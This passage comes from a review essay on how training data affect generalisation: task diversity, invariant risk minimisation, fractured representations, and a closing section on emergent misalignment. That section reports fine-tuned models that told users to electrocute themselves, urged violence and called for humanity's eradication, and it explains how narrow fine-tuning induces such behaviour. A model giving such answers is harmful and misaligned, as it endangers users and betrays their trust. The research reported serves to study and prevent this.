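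All the weight vectors had ten entries and length one, so they lay on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. Goddard and colleagues picked a point on the sphere as the pole and took training tasks only from the cap around it, up to an angle φ from the pole. A cap of 15 degrees is a small patch, 90 degrees is a hemisphere and 180 degrees is the whole sphere. They trained twelve models with caps from 15 to 180 degrees and tested each in narrow bands at every distance from the pole.

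Models trained on caps smaller than about 120 degrees did well on new tasks inside their cap and worse on tasks outside it. With caps of about 120 degrees or more, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks at 175 degrees, almost exactly opposite the pole. With noisy outputs, this change happened at about 135 degrees.

The distance these models covered is easy to overstate. A task at 175 degrees is almost opposite the pole, but it is only 55 degrees from the edge of a 120-degree cap, and in ten dimensions that cap covers about 94 per cent of the sphere. The remaining 6 per cent is still a real gap. A model that answered with the nearest training task would have an average squared error of 2 − 2cos 55°, or about 0.85, while always answering zero gives an error of 1. Goddard and colleagues point out that even an ideal statistician who assumed that every task came from the training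 distribution could do no better, because that distribution rules out every vector outside the cap. The transformers had far lower errors. The share of the sphere covered does not explain the switch, because the models switched at about the same angle in three dimensions, where a 120-degree cap covers only 75 per cent of the sphere. The number of layers made no difference either.

Least squares works for weight vectors in any direction, so a model that learned it from any cap would generalise to the whole sphere. Models trained on narrow caps appear to have learned something more specialised. When the prompt contained only a few examples, they had lower error inside their cap than least squares, presumably because they favoured answers near the pole. This helps less as the cap widens, and models trained on wide caps performed much like least squares. A specialised method can therefore suit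 the training tasks better than a general one, which may be why a model doesn't learn the general method until the tasks are spread widely enough.

Training on more tasks did not make up for a lack of this spread. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 different tasks from caps of each size. Models trained on few tasks memorised them. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap generalised within the cap but failed on the far side. Models needed many tasks from a wide cap to do well everywhere. These results are a problem for measuring diversity by counting tasks, and also for a strict version of the coverage view, since the best models handled tasks unlike any in their training data.

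### Measuring the match between training and test tasks

The cap angle describes only the training tasks, but how well a model does also depends on which tasks it meets in the test. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derive a measure that compares the two. They analyse a simplified transformer that performs regression in context, and whose error they can calculate when the number of dimensions d is large. The training tasks vary by different amounts in different directions, and a covariance matrix C_train records these amounts. Another matrix, C_test, does the same for the test tasks. One part of the model's error depends on how the two sets of directions match:

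misalignment = tr(C_test K)/d,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix K has the same main directions as C_train but ranks them in the opposite order, with its largest values where the training tasks varied least. Misalignment is therefore high if the test tasks vary most in directions that the training tasks neglected.

A simpler measure, tr(C_test C_train⁻¹)/d, follows the same logic. Suppose the training tasks vary in two directions, with variance 1.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. If the test tasks have the same variances, the measure is (1.8/1.8 + 0.2/0.2)/2 = 1. If they vary only in the first direction, with variance 2, it is (2/1.8)/2, or about 0.56. If they vary only in the second, also with variance 2, it is (2/0.2)/2 = 5, nine times as high.

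The full measure also accounts for the limited number of training tasks, k. The main component of K is approximately (R_k + σI)⁻¹, where R_k is the covariance of the k training tasks and I is the identity matrix. σ represents all sources of uncertainty about the tasks, such as noisy outputs and short prompts. It also keeps the inverse finite in directions where the training tasks did not vary.

Letey and colleagues tested the measure on a standard two-layer transformer, keeping the training distribution fixed and varying the test distribution. The rank correlation between misalignment and error was 0.99. The simpler measure reached 0.96, so comparing directions accounts for most of the predictive power. CKA, the similarity score from the city experiments, reached only 0.39 when applied to the two covariance matrices.

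The theory also predicts that adding distinct training tasks can increase error when the test tasks lie in directions where the training tasks vary only weakly. Perhaps the model then learns the training distribution more exactly, including how little the tasks vary in those directions. Training on the same distribution as the test isn't always best either. If there are few training tasks, concentrating them more heavily on the main directions can lower error, because the model learns a few directions well instead of many poorly. This advantage shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and too much concentration raises error however many tasks there are. Training tasks therefore need to cover the directions densely enough as well as widely enough. Nobody knows how to write down the covariance matrices for tasks such as translation or medical advice, so developers can't yet use the measure to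 choose which data to collect, even though it shows what matters in principle.

### Attempts to get breadth from the objective

Collecting broad data is expensive, and researchers have long hoped to get the same benefit by changing what training optimises. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) is a well-known proposal of this kind, and it also starts from cows and camels. Suppose 80 per cent of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90 per cent in another. The link between cows and grass varies between countries, but the link between cows and their shape doesn't. Ordinary training loses this information because it pools and shuffles the photographs. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead keeps datasets collected under different conditions separate and calls them environments. It requires a representation for which the same readout is optimal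 in every environment.

One of their examples has a cause X₁, an outcome Y that equals X₁ plus noise, and a gauge X₂ that measures Y with an error of variance 1. X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best prediction of Y from both inputs is as follows.

| Environment | Weight on the cause X₁ | Weight on the gauge X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 10 | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 |
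| Variance 20 | 1/21 ≈ 0.05 | 20/21 ≈ 0.95 |

Ordinary training therefore relies almost entirely on the gauge, and its predictions go badly wrong if the gauge breaks. The weights differ between the environments, so IRM rejects this solution. If the representation keeps only X₁, the best weight is exactly 1 in both environments, so IRM accepts it even though it predicts less accurately on the training data.

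IRM minimises the total error over all environments, on the condition that the readout is optimal in each. This problem is very hard to solve when the model is a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. They multiply the network's predictions by a number w, fixed at 1, and penalise the square of the slope of each environment's error with respect to w. The slope is zero when scaling the predictions up or down would not reduce the error in that environment.

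The guarantee still depends on broad training data. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains that the main theorem behind it covers only linear representations with linear readouts and requires sufficiently diverse training environments. If two countries had the same share of cows on grass, for example, comparing them would not show whether grass is a reliable cue.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether such methods help in practice. The team built DomainBed, which compares nine algorithms, including IRM and ordinary training, on seven image datasets. Each dataset is divided into domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. In each run, they trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out. They gave every algorithm the same number of tuning attempts and trained 45,900 networks in all. Carefully tuned ordinary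 training matched the state of the art across the datasets. On one of them, PACS, its average accuracy was 85.7 per cent, against 84.5 for the best published result.

Some of that lead over published results may have come from a larger network and from data augmentation (training on cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the images). Augmentation is itself an easy way to widen the training data's coverage. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that many earlier papers did not explain how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test domain to do so.

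Later comparisons have mostly agreed. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists similar findings from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, and from training spread over many separate data holders. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on data that combine several signals, such as video and sound. They compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, and also with an "oracle" trained directly on data from the test domain. These are some of the average accuracies:

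| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment of speakers | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which fits the second and last rows better than the others. An improvement of eight points in detecting motor faults is substantial. But the best method varied across rows, and on motors, the one that did best in kitchens did slightly worse than ordinary training. A developer who doesn't know the test domain can't tell which to choose. In every row, data from the test domain helped more than any change of objective.

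Ordinary training can still be the wrong choice if the worst case matters most. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a rule that has a 30 per cent error rate in every domain with one that has no errors in half the domains and a 50 per cent error rate in the rest. Ordinary training selects the second rule because its average error rate is lower, at 25 per cent. If each domain were a hospital, the first rule would be better for those where the second is wrong half the time.

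### Tests outside the data along a named factor

A varied training set may still not cover the new places where a model is used. In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) cite a model trained to identify animals in over 3 million camera-trap images from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97 per cent accurate within that domain, but its accuracy dropped to as little as 36 per cent on other datasets from the same region. They argue that benchmarks can't establish that a model will transfer, because no test set contains all the variation of real use, and that the only true test of a model for a given use is on data from that use. Their article is a perspective piece with no new experiments, and the 36 per cent figure is the worst result from an older study. Their advice is still sound for someone deciding whether to install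 a model in a particular forest.

Such a local test doesn't show why a model succeeds. If a model does well in a new forest, its representation may be general, or its training set may have contained a forest just like it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to choose a factor, such as drawing style, the pairing of colour and shape, or the direction of a weight vector, and build test cases that lie outside the training data along that factor. They also need a comparison model trained on the same amount of data, with such cases included. The CLIP study had both. Without the comparison model, an accuracy of 17.8 per cent could have meant only that drawings are hard to recognise. The study also required access to the training data and a way to find every drawing in them, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

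Passing such a test on one factor is weak evidence that a model will pass on the others. Goddard and colleagues list regression experiments in which transformers failed when the inputs came from a new distribution, when the kind of function changed, or when the test vectors were at right angles to all the training vectors. The last failure resembles the case of the missing fifth feature in the linear theory. Goddard and colleagues suspect that the transformers failed on new inputs because the training inputs varied too little. When they trained their own models on more varied inputs, they saw a similar but noisier switch to generalising.

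## The case that good results can hide a poor representation

A model could give the right answer to every possible input and still have a poor representation, meaning that it holds its knowledge in a form that is hard to build on. Nobody would notice until they tried to teach it something new. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training tends to produce such networks. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. The opposing view, which they call representational optimism, is that good representations develop on their own as models and datasets grow.

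### Fracture and entanglement

A representation is fractured if the network encodes one regularity in several unconnected pieces and uses different pieces in different contexts. It is entangled if changing one behaviour disturbs unrelated ones. In an image generator, for example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the foliage in the background. Ideally, a representation encodes each regularity once (unified) and keeps independent regularities separate (factored).

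A drawing of a face illustrates why fracture could matter. Suppose the eyes are at horizontal positions 0.3 and −0.3. One network ignores the sign of the position and stores a single number, c = 0.3, for both eyes. Another stores c₁ = 0.3 for the right eye and c₂ = 0.3 for the left. Both networks draw the same face. If both are then trained on examples in which the right eye has moved to 0.4, with no examples of the left side, the first network moves both eyes, because they depend on the same number, while the second moves only the right one. The first network is therefore correct about the left eye if the new face is symmetrical, but wrong if it is lopsided. A unified representation helps only when the new task follows the same regularity.

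Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to do the most harm where training data are sparse, because a principle that the network applies only in familiar contexts won't help it there. They also expect fracture to slow later learning. If a model does arithmetic one way for calculus and another way for physics, a better method learned in calculus won't improve its physics. And they think fracture limits creativity, since inventing a new face requires knowing what faces have in common.

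### Two networks that draw the same skull

Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the software produced a new generation by making random changes to them. Visitors could publish their results for others to continue. Nobody set a target, but over time people found skulls, butterflies, apples and thousands of other interesting images.

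A separate small network draws each image. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every input in its domain. Researchers can plot each inner neuron's activity the same way and so see the whole representation at once, which is impossible for a language model.

To make a fair comparison, Kumar and colleagues first converted the evolved skull network, which had irregular wiring, into a standard layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to match the skull's colour at every pixel, and it produced a skull that looks identical to the first.

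The networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network contains a patchwork of irregular, finely detailed patterns, and the two sides of the skull don't become symmetrical until the output layer.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, changing one weight altered how far the mouth opened, changing another made the skull wink, and most changes left a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem around the top of the fruit, while changing a weight in its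 trained copy often altered the stem, body and colour together. They selected the paper's examples to show both methods at their best and published all the others. However, they still judged by eye which changes were meaningful, and they did so for just three images.

The trained network might look disorderly only because researchers vary the wrong things. Suppose a network stores the eye position c and the mouth width m as two sums, a = c + m and b = c − m. Changing a alone moves the eyes and widens the mouth, so the network looks entangled. But raising a and b by the same amount moves only the eyes, and gradient descent on examples about eyes would do that, so this mixing is harmless. Kumar and colleagues doubt that it explains their result, because the trained network contains many fine patterns that look nothing like a skull. The contrast also remained when they examined activity along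 other directions and when they changed many weights at once in random combinations. These checks make the objection less plausible, though they cover only some of the possible directions. The contrast also persisted when they trained networks with more conventional neurons.

The two networks also received very different information. In the evolved skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything resembling a skull, and later features inherited it. People chose the parents at every generation, and people like symmetry. The trained network was given only one finished picture, which doesn't show the mouth opening. The multitask theory gives no reason to expect a network to represent a variable that no training answer depends on, so it would roughly predict disorder here. The experiment establishes that identical outputs don't guarantee similar representations, but it didn't test varied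 training data. Kumar and colleagues propose training one network on two skulls, then four, then eight. They think the representation might eventually become unified, or might fracture further as the loss improves.

They suspect that the cause is the pursuit of a fixed target rather than gradient descent itself. In an earlier study, researchers used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as explicit targets, without people choosing the parents. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues more broadly that minimising the average training error systematically produces fractured, entangled representations, since different internal mechanisms can give the same behaviour. That paper has no experiments, and the fact that different mechanisms can give the same behaviour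 shows only that the data don't rule out a poor representation.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The skull network trained on every pixel, so it never had to handle a new case. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger model that did generalise. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. For each system, it received the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals and had to predict the next positions. On solar systems outside the training set, its predictions explained over 99.99 per cent of the variance in the positions.

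A model can predict orbits in more than one way. Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse, which is enough to extend it. Newton explained the ellipses with a force proportional to

m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems other than orbits. If the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should need only a few examples to predict forces.

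Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits, to find the law its predictions followed. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law each time.

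But the comparison model had an advantage because it was given the masses. When the sun is far heavier than a planet, the planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a model given only positions has little information about that mass. This could explain mistakes about mass, but it doesn't as easily explain the formulas that leave out distance. Symbolic regression also returns some formula even when the predictions follow no simple law. The five formulas are therefore good evidence that the model had no common force law, but weaker evidence that it had five separate ones.

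In another test, which did not depend on forces, they made 100 small datasets in which the answers were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and fine-tuned the model on each. A model that represents orbits by these variables should make similar predictions for orbits with similar values. The fine-tuned model often made similar predictions for orbits with very different values, and different predictions for orbits with very similar ones.

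Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such models instead learn just enough for the task they are trained on. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict moves from the record of a game, and about 90 per cent or more of their top predictions were legal. They then fine-tuned one network to reconstruct the board. Its boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. Networks that relied more on the true board in these tests also did better when fine-tuned on new questions, such as which colour had more pieces.

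Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit model had failed for reasons that are easy to fix. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model began training with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had only partly learned this. A linear probe on its token vectors explained about 86 per cent of the variance in position, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A model that represents position this poorly can't compute distances accurately, and so can't compute the force.

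They therefore trained transformers on exact coordinates from a simpler set of simulated orbits, adding noise to the past positions so that the models learned to tolerate errors. With 100 past positions, a model encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, it encoded the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). In Newtonian mechanics, two positions are enough to predict the next one because they give the planet's location and velocity.

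Both models were trained on the same type of data, so the difference came from the architecture. The model with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer choosing by prediction error would have picked the model with the less precise representation of force. This supports the sceptics' main point about scores. But it weakens the link to fracture. An ellipse is a single compact description that applies to every orbit in the data, so a representation can be coherent without being the one the next task needs.

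Liu and colleagues used an easier setting than Vafa and colleagues. They gave every sun the same mass, so the force per unit of a planet's mass depended only on the planet's current position. They also relied on linear probes, which can't show that the model uses the information it encodes.

### When networks do find a clean solution

Small networks trained on modular arithmetic are the best-known counterexample to the hypothesis. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do after 12. Dividing 1 by 2 gives 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. There are 9,312 such division problems, and a network that memorises half of them cannot answer the rest.

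*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical run with a two-layer transformer trained on half of a set of problems. The model answered nearly all of its training problems correctly in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps, reaching 99 per cent at about 79,000. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". The change looks sudden, but it develops gradually inside the network as irregular activity gives way to highly regular patterns.

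Gradient descent can therefore replace a memorised solution with a general one, even when the training loss is already low. Kumar and colleagues accept this but point out that grokking depends on the size of the dataset and on weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps weights small. Nobody knows how often something similar happens in a large model learning thousands of skills at once. Earlier experiments found that the number of training steps needed to generalise grows exponentially as the training set shrinks, so networks may rarely reach the general solution on topics with little data.

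### Rewarding regular activity

Sheppard and colleagues tried to make gradient descent find regular representations by changing the loss. Alongside the main network they train a second one, which they call a unified factored organizer (UFO). It compresses the main network's activity into two or four numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original from them. The main network minimises

task loss + λ × reconstruction error,

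where λ sets the strength of the second term. The added loss therefore rewards the main network for solving its task with activity simple enough for a tiny network to compress.

The main network could raise its reward just by making all its activity very small, so the method rescales the activity before compressing it. The reward would also be undermined if the UFO learned to reconstruct irregular activity, so the UFO trains only on the activity it already reconstructs best, often just a tenth of the total. In one version of the method, the UFO compresses a single neuron's responses to many inputs, and in another it compresses a whole layer's responses to one input. Both versions can also work on a transformer's attention weights, which control how much information each position in the sequence takes from the others.

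Sheppard and colleagues first trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly. With the added loss, more neurons had symmetrical patterns, and some of the patterns clearly showed parts of the butterfly. The improvement depended on the random starting weights and careful tuning, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. They judged these representations by eye, as Kumar and colleagues had.

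The numerical test used division modulo 97. The table gives the median number of training steps, over eight runs, needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy on problems outside the training set.

| Added loss | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| Attention, each weight across problems | 8,000 | 11,000 (6 of 8 runs succeeded) |
| Attention, all weights in a layer for one problem | 13,000 | 16,000 |
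| Neurons, each neuron across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8 runs succeeded) | 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| Neurons, a whole layer for one problem | 31,000 | 66,000 |

The best version made grokking 12 times faster with weight decay and 114 times faster without it. These figures count training steps and leave out the extra computation for the UFO. They also depend on the baseline, since Sheppard and colleagues chose a weight decay at which ordinary training takes about 100,000 steps.

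Part of the gain may have little to do with learning what a regular representation looks like. A UFO with fixed random weights still cut the number of steps from 98,000 to 33,000 when it compressed a layer's attention weights. Forcing the activity into a few dimensions may alone help with modular division, which has a compact solution. But with the same restriction on single attention weights, seven of eight runs failed to generalise within the 150,000 steps allowed, so a fixed restriction can also hinder generalisation.

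Ordinary training also reached 99 per cent in every run, so the added loss changed how quickly the network generalised rather than whether it did. The experiment shows that rewarding regular activity can improve learning, at least on this task, but it can't show that ordinary training leaves networks stuck with a poor representation. The version that compresses one neuron at a time needs a separate slot for every possible input, which is impractical for language. Sheppard and colleagues have not yet tested any version on large models.

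### What would count as evidence in a large model

Kumar and colleagues see hints of fracture in language models. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but always gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Its successor GPT-4 got such questions right. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list, but not every other word in a sentence. It also drew a man's hand with an extra thumb but couldn't do the same for an ape's.

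These examples have other explanations. Replacement words have to fit the grammar of a sentence, whereas replacement numbers don't have to fit anything, and web data probably contain more pictures of unusual human hands than of unusual ape hands. The coverage view would predict the same failures. Kumar and colleagues also argue that GPT-4 may have improved through better coverage and still be fractured inside. If so, answers alone can't test the hypothesis, and researchers need to look inside the model or watch how it learns.

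The evidence from inside large models is mixed so far. Kumar and colleagues cite studies in which language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each for a certain range of numbers. Sheppard and colleagues cite others in which models arrange the days of the week, colours and counts in orderly geometric patterns. They suggest that models may have unified representations of topics with plenty of data and fractured ones of topics with little. That would also fit the multitask view, since large models train on many tasks that use the same concepts, while the skull network trained on only one. If so, the hypothesis would apply mainly to rare topics and would be closer to the coverage view than it first appears.

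A better test would start with a skill that a large model performs equally well in many contexts, such as adding up objects. Researchers would identify the internal activity that represents the total when the objects are pencils, alter it, and see whether the totals for chickens also change. The results would be evidence of fracture if disabling the components used for one kind of object left the other totals intact. They would be evidence of entanglement if altering the total also disturbed something unrelated, such as grammar. If the same components served every kind of object, including rare ones, and altering them changed only the totals, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis for this skill.

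Researchers could also teach the model a new rule in one context, such as giving totals of pencils in base 9, and test it in others. If the rule carried over to chickens without further training, the model would probably have a shared representation of addition. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned that the rule applies only to pencils. Park's work with the invented cities also found that a model can fail to generalise new knowledge even when its original representation is unified.

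## The case that what the examples teach matters more than their variety

Fine-tuning a language model on a few thousand examples of one kind can change its behaviour on almost any subject. The variety and coverage of the data would not lead us to expect this, because the examples are all alike and very different from most of the questions that later reveal the change. Researchers who hold the fourth view attribute the change to what the examples teach. Examples can imply a purpose or reason for the behaviour they show, and a model may learn that as well as the behaviour itself. The evidence comes from experiments with this kind of narrow data and from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic found that a small set of carefully reasoned answers worked better than ten times as much data that mostly just showed correct behaviour.

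### Broad misbehaviour from insecure code

In the best-known experiment, Betley and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, such as a database query that an attacker could take over. Drake and Eberstadt, who reused the data in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), point out that no comment in the code mentions the flaw, so harmful intent is not explicit in any single example.

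Betley and colleagues then asked the model eight open questions that had nothing to do with code. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. About 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples in which the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 but 4.7 per cent for an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the experiment on the open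 model and got 6.6 per cent.

Each insecure example fits both a narrow lesson (write flawed code) and a broad one (harm the user), just as a picture of a cow on grass fits two ways of recognising cows, by the animal or by the grass. The models learned the broad lesson, and controls help to show why. Models fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests did not become misaligned, so training on code was not the cause. Models trained on insecure code did not become misaligned either when the user had requested the code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, so the same flaws taught a different lesson when the request explained them. Drake and Eberstadt found something similar with inoculation, a method in which the training prompts openly ask for the unwanted behaviour. It cut the rate of misalignment in one of their models from 4.75 per cent to zero.

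Eight questions are weak evidence for such a broad claim, so Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They left out prompts on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways, so that rate alone is a poor measure of what a model has learned.

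Training on good answers can also cause misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers led to broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers did too, to a lesser degree.

Lessons that have nothing to do with harm can also spread to unrelated topics. In another experiment from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and it answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), using either right-leaning or left-leaning answers, all factually defensible and written in dry academic prose. Each model's views on criminal justice, the environment and cultural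 taste shifted in the direction of its training answers. When asked open questions about what it thought of various social groups, the right-leaning model gave extreme answers 28 per cent of the time, while the original model never did.

Graham and colleagues think that their models inferred a political identity from the data, but this can only be part of the explanation. On prompts that invited hard-left views, the original model scored 0.11 for extremity on a scale from 0 to 1. The left-leaning model scored 0.37, but the right-leaning model's score also rose, to 0.31. Fine-tuning seems to have made both models more likely to go along with extreme prompts of any kind.

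### Why a model learns the broad lesson

Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. In Zhang and colleagues' summary of the work, the broad solution is more efficient, meaning it fits the training data with a smaller change to the weights, and more stable, meaning the fit holds up better under small disturbances.

A variant of the cow example shows how this could happen. Suppose that pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, has left a model with two features. One stands for harmful answers in general and has the value 2 on every question. The other stands for harmful medical answers and has the value 1 on medical questions and 0 elsewhere. The model's tendency to give a harmful answer is a weighted sum of the two, with weights w_g and w_m that start at zero. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice raises this sum to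 1 on medical questions:

2w_g + w_m = 1.

The narrow solution is (0, 1), and its squared weights add up to 1. Gradient descent from zero ends at (2/5, 1/5), whose squared weights add up to only 1/5. The model's tendency to give a harmful answer to a cooking question is then 2 × 2/5 = 4/5, almost as high as on medical questions. If the data also contained even one harmless answer to a question on another subject, only (0, 1) would fit all the data.

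Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the schedule for the size of the training steps while fine-tuning one model on risky financial advice. Some schedules repeatedly raised the step size, which can move a model out of one solution and into another. No run produced a model that behaved clearly better on other subjects and had an equally low training loss. Across most of their models and datasets, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more broadly misaligned it became. This agrees with the account of Soligo and colleagues, although all the schedules may have led to the same solution.

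The narrow solution can be easier to learn if the model has enough freedom to change. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts changes to the weights to a small number of directions. This number is called the rank. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code at different ranks. The share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4 per cent at rank 1 to 1.3 per cent at rank 64, and to about 0.3 per cent when they fine-tuned all the weights. They suggest that a restricted model reuses an existing general tendency towards harm, while an unrestricted one can build a separate mechanism for insecure code. But when they fine-tuned all the weights on bad medical advice, about 22 per cent of the answers were misaligned. How broadly a model generalises therefore depends on the combination of data and training method.

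*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for the coverage view. For each of 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, the researchers measured how far the original model's activity was from its average activity on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful data and scored its answers. The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The original models showed almost no such correlation. The −0.73 is for the layer of each network that predicted best, but many other layers showed the same trend.

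These distances depend on the model as well as the data, because two prompts are close if pretraining has led the model to represent them similarly. The finding therefore supports coverage only when coverage is measured in the model's representations. A question about making money may seem unrelated to one about medicine, yet the model may represent them similarly, perhaps because both ask for advice.

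The format of the examples matters as well. Li and colleagues rewrote chat datasets as code, for example by turning a statement of musical taste into a function that returns it, and also rewrote the insecure code as advice. With the same content, the code format produced 52.5 per cent less misalignment on average than the advice format. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *An Emergent Mirage*, where they trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. About 40 good examples seemed to correct the model, and it then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the team made them similar in length, the resistance disappeared. Models evidently also learn from features of a dataset that its designers didn't intend to teach.

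Many researchers describe the broad lesson as a misaligned persona, a character that the model learned about in pretraining and that fine-tuning strengthens. They have found directions in a model's activity that raise or lower the rate of misaligned answers. The evidence fits several related tendencies better than a single persona, however. Li and colleagues dispute that there is only one. In their experiments, the directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were similar, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt, who accept the persona account, also find that the persona is only partly shared across datasets.

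### Whether narrow fine-tuning is a fair test

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, warn that models trained only on narrow data may be poor guides to ordinary training, which mixes many kinds of data. They studied 33 such models, six trained on harmful advice. They ran each model and its original on unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few words. When they added this difference to the model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text much like its fine-tuning data, whatever the prompt. An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad purpose of the training for 91 per cent of the models, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that could only question the models, even with ten times as many questions. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of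 this kind.

They suspect overfitting. If every example has the same theme, the model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. When they replaced this constant part of the activity with the original model's, predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two models out of three. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace considerably. Adding two ordinary documents for every fine-tuning document nearly removed it, though the models then tended to learn the intended material less well.

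The mixing experiments used models trained on false facts, so they don't show that emergent misalignment would disappear in the same way. Graham and colleagues report that the ideological shift they observed survived mixing with generic data. In the two-feature example, data that contradict the broad solution rule it out, but generic data may contain few political questions. Minder and colleagues' objection is a good reason to expect weaker effects from ordinary training, but it doesn't show that there would be none.

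### Training on reasons

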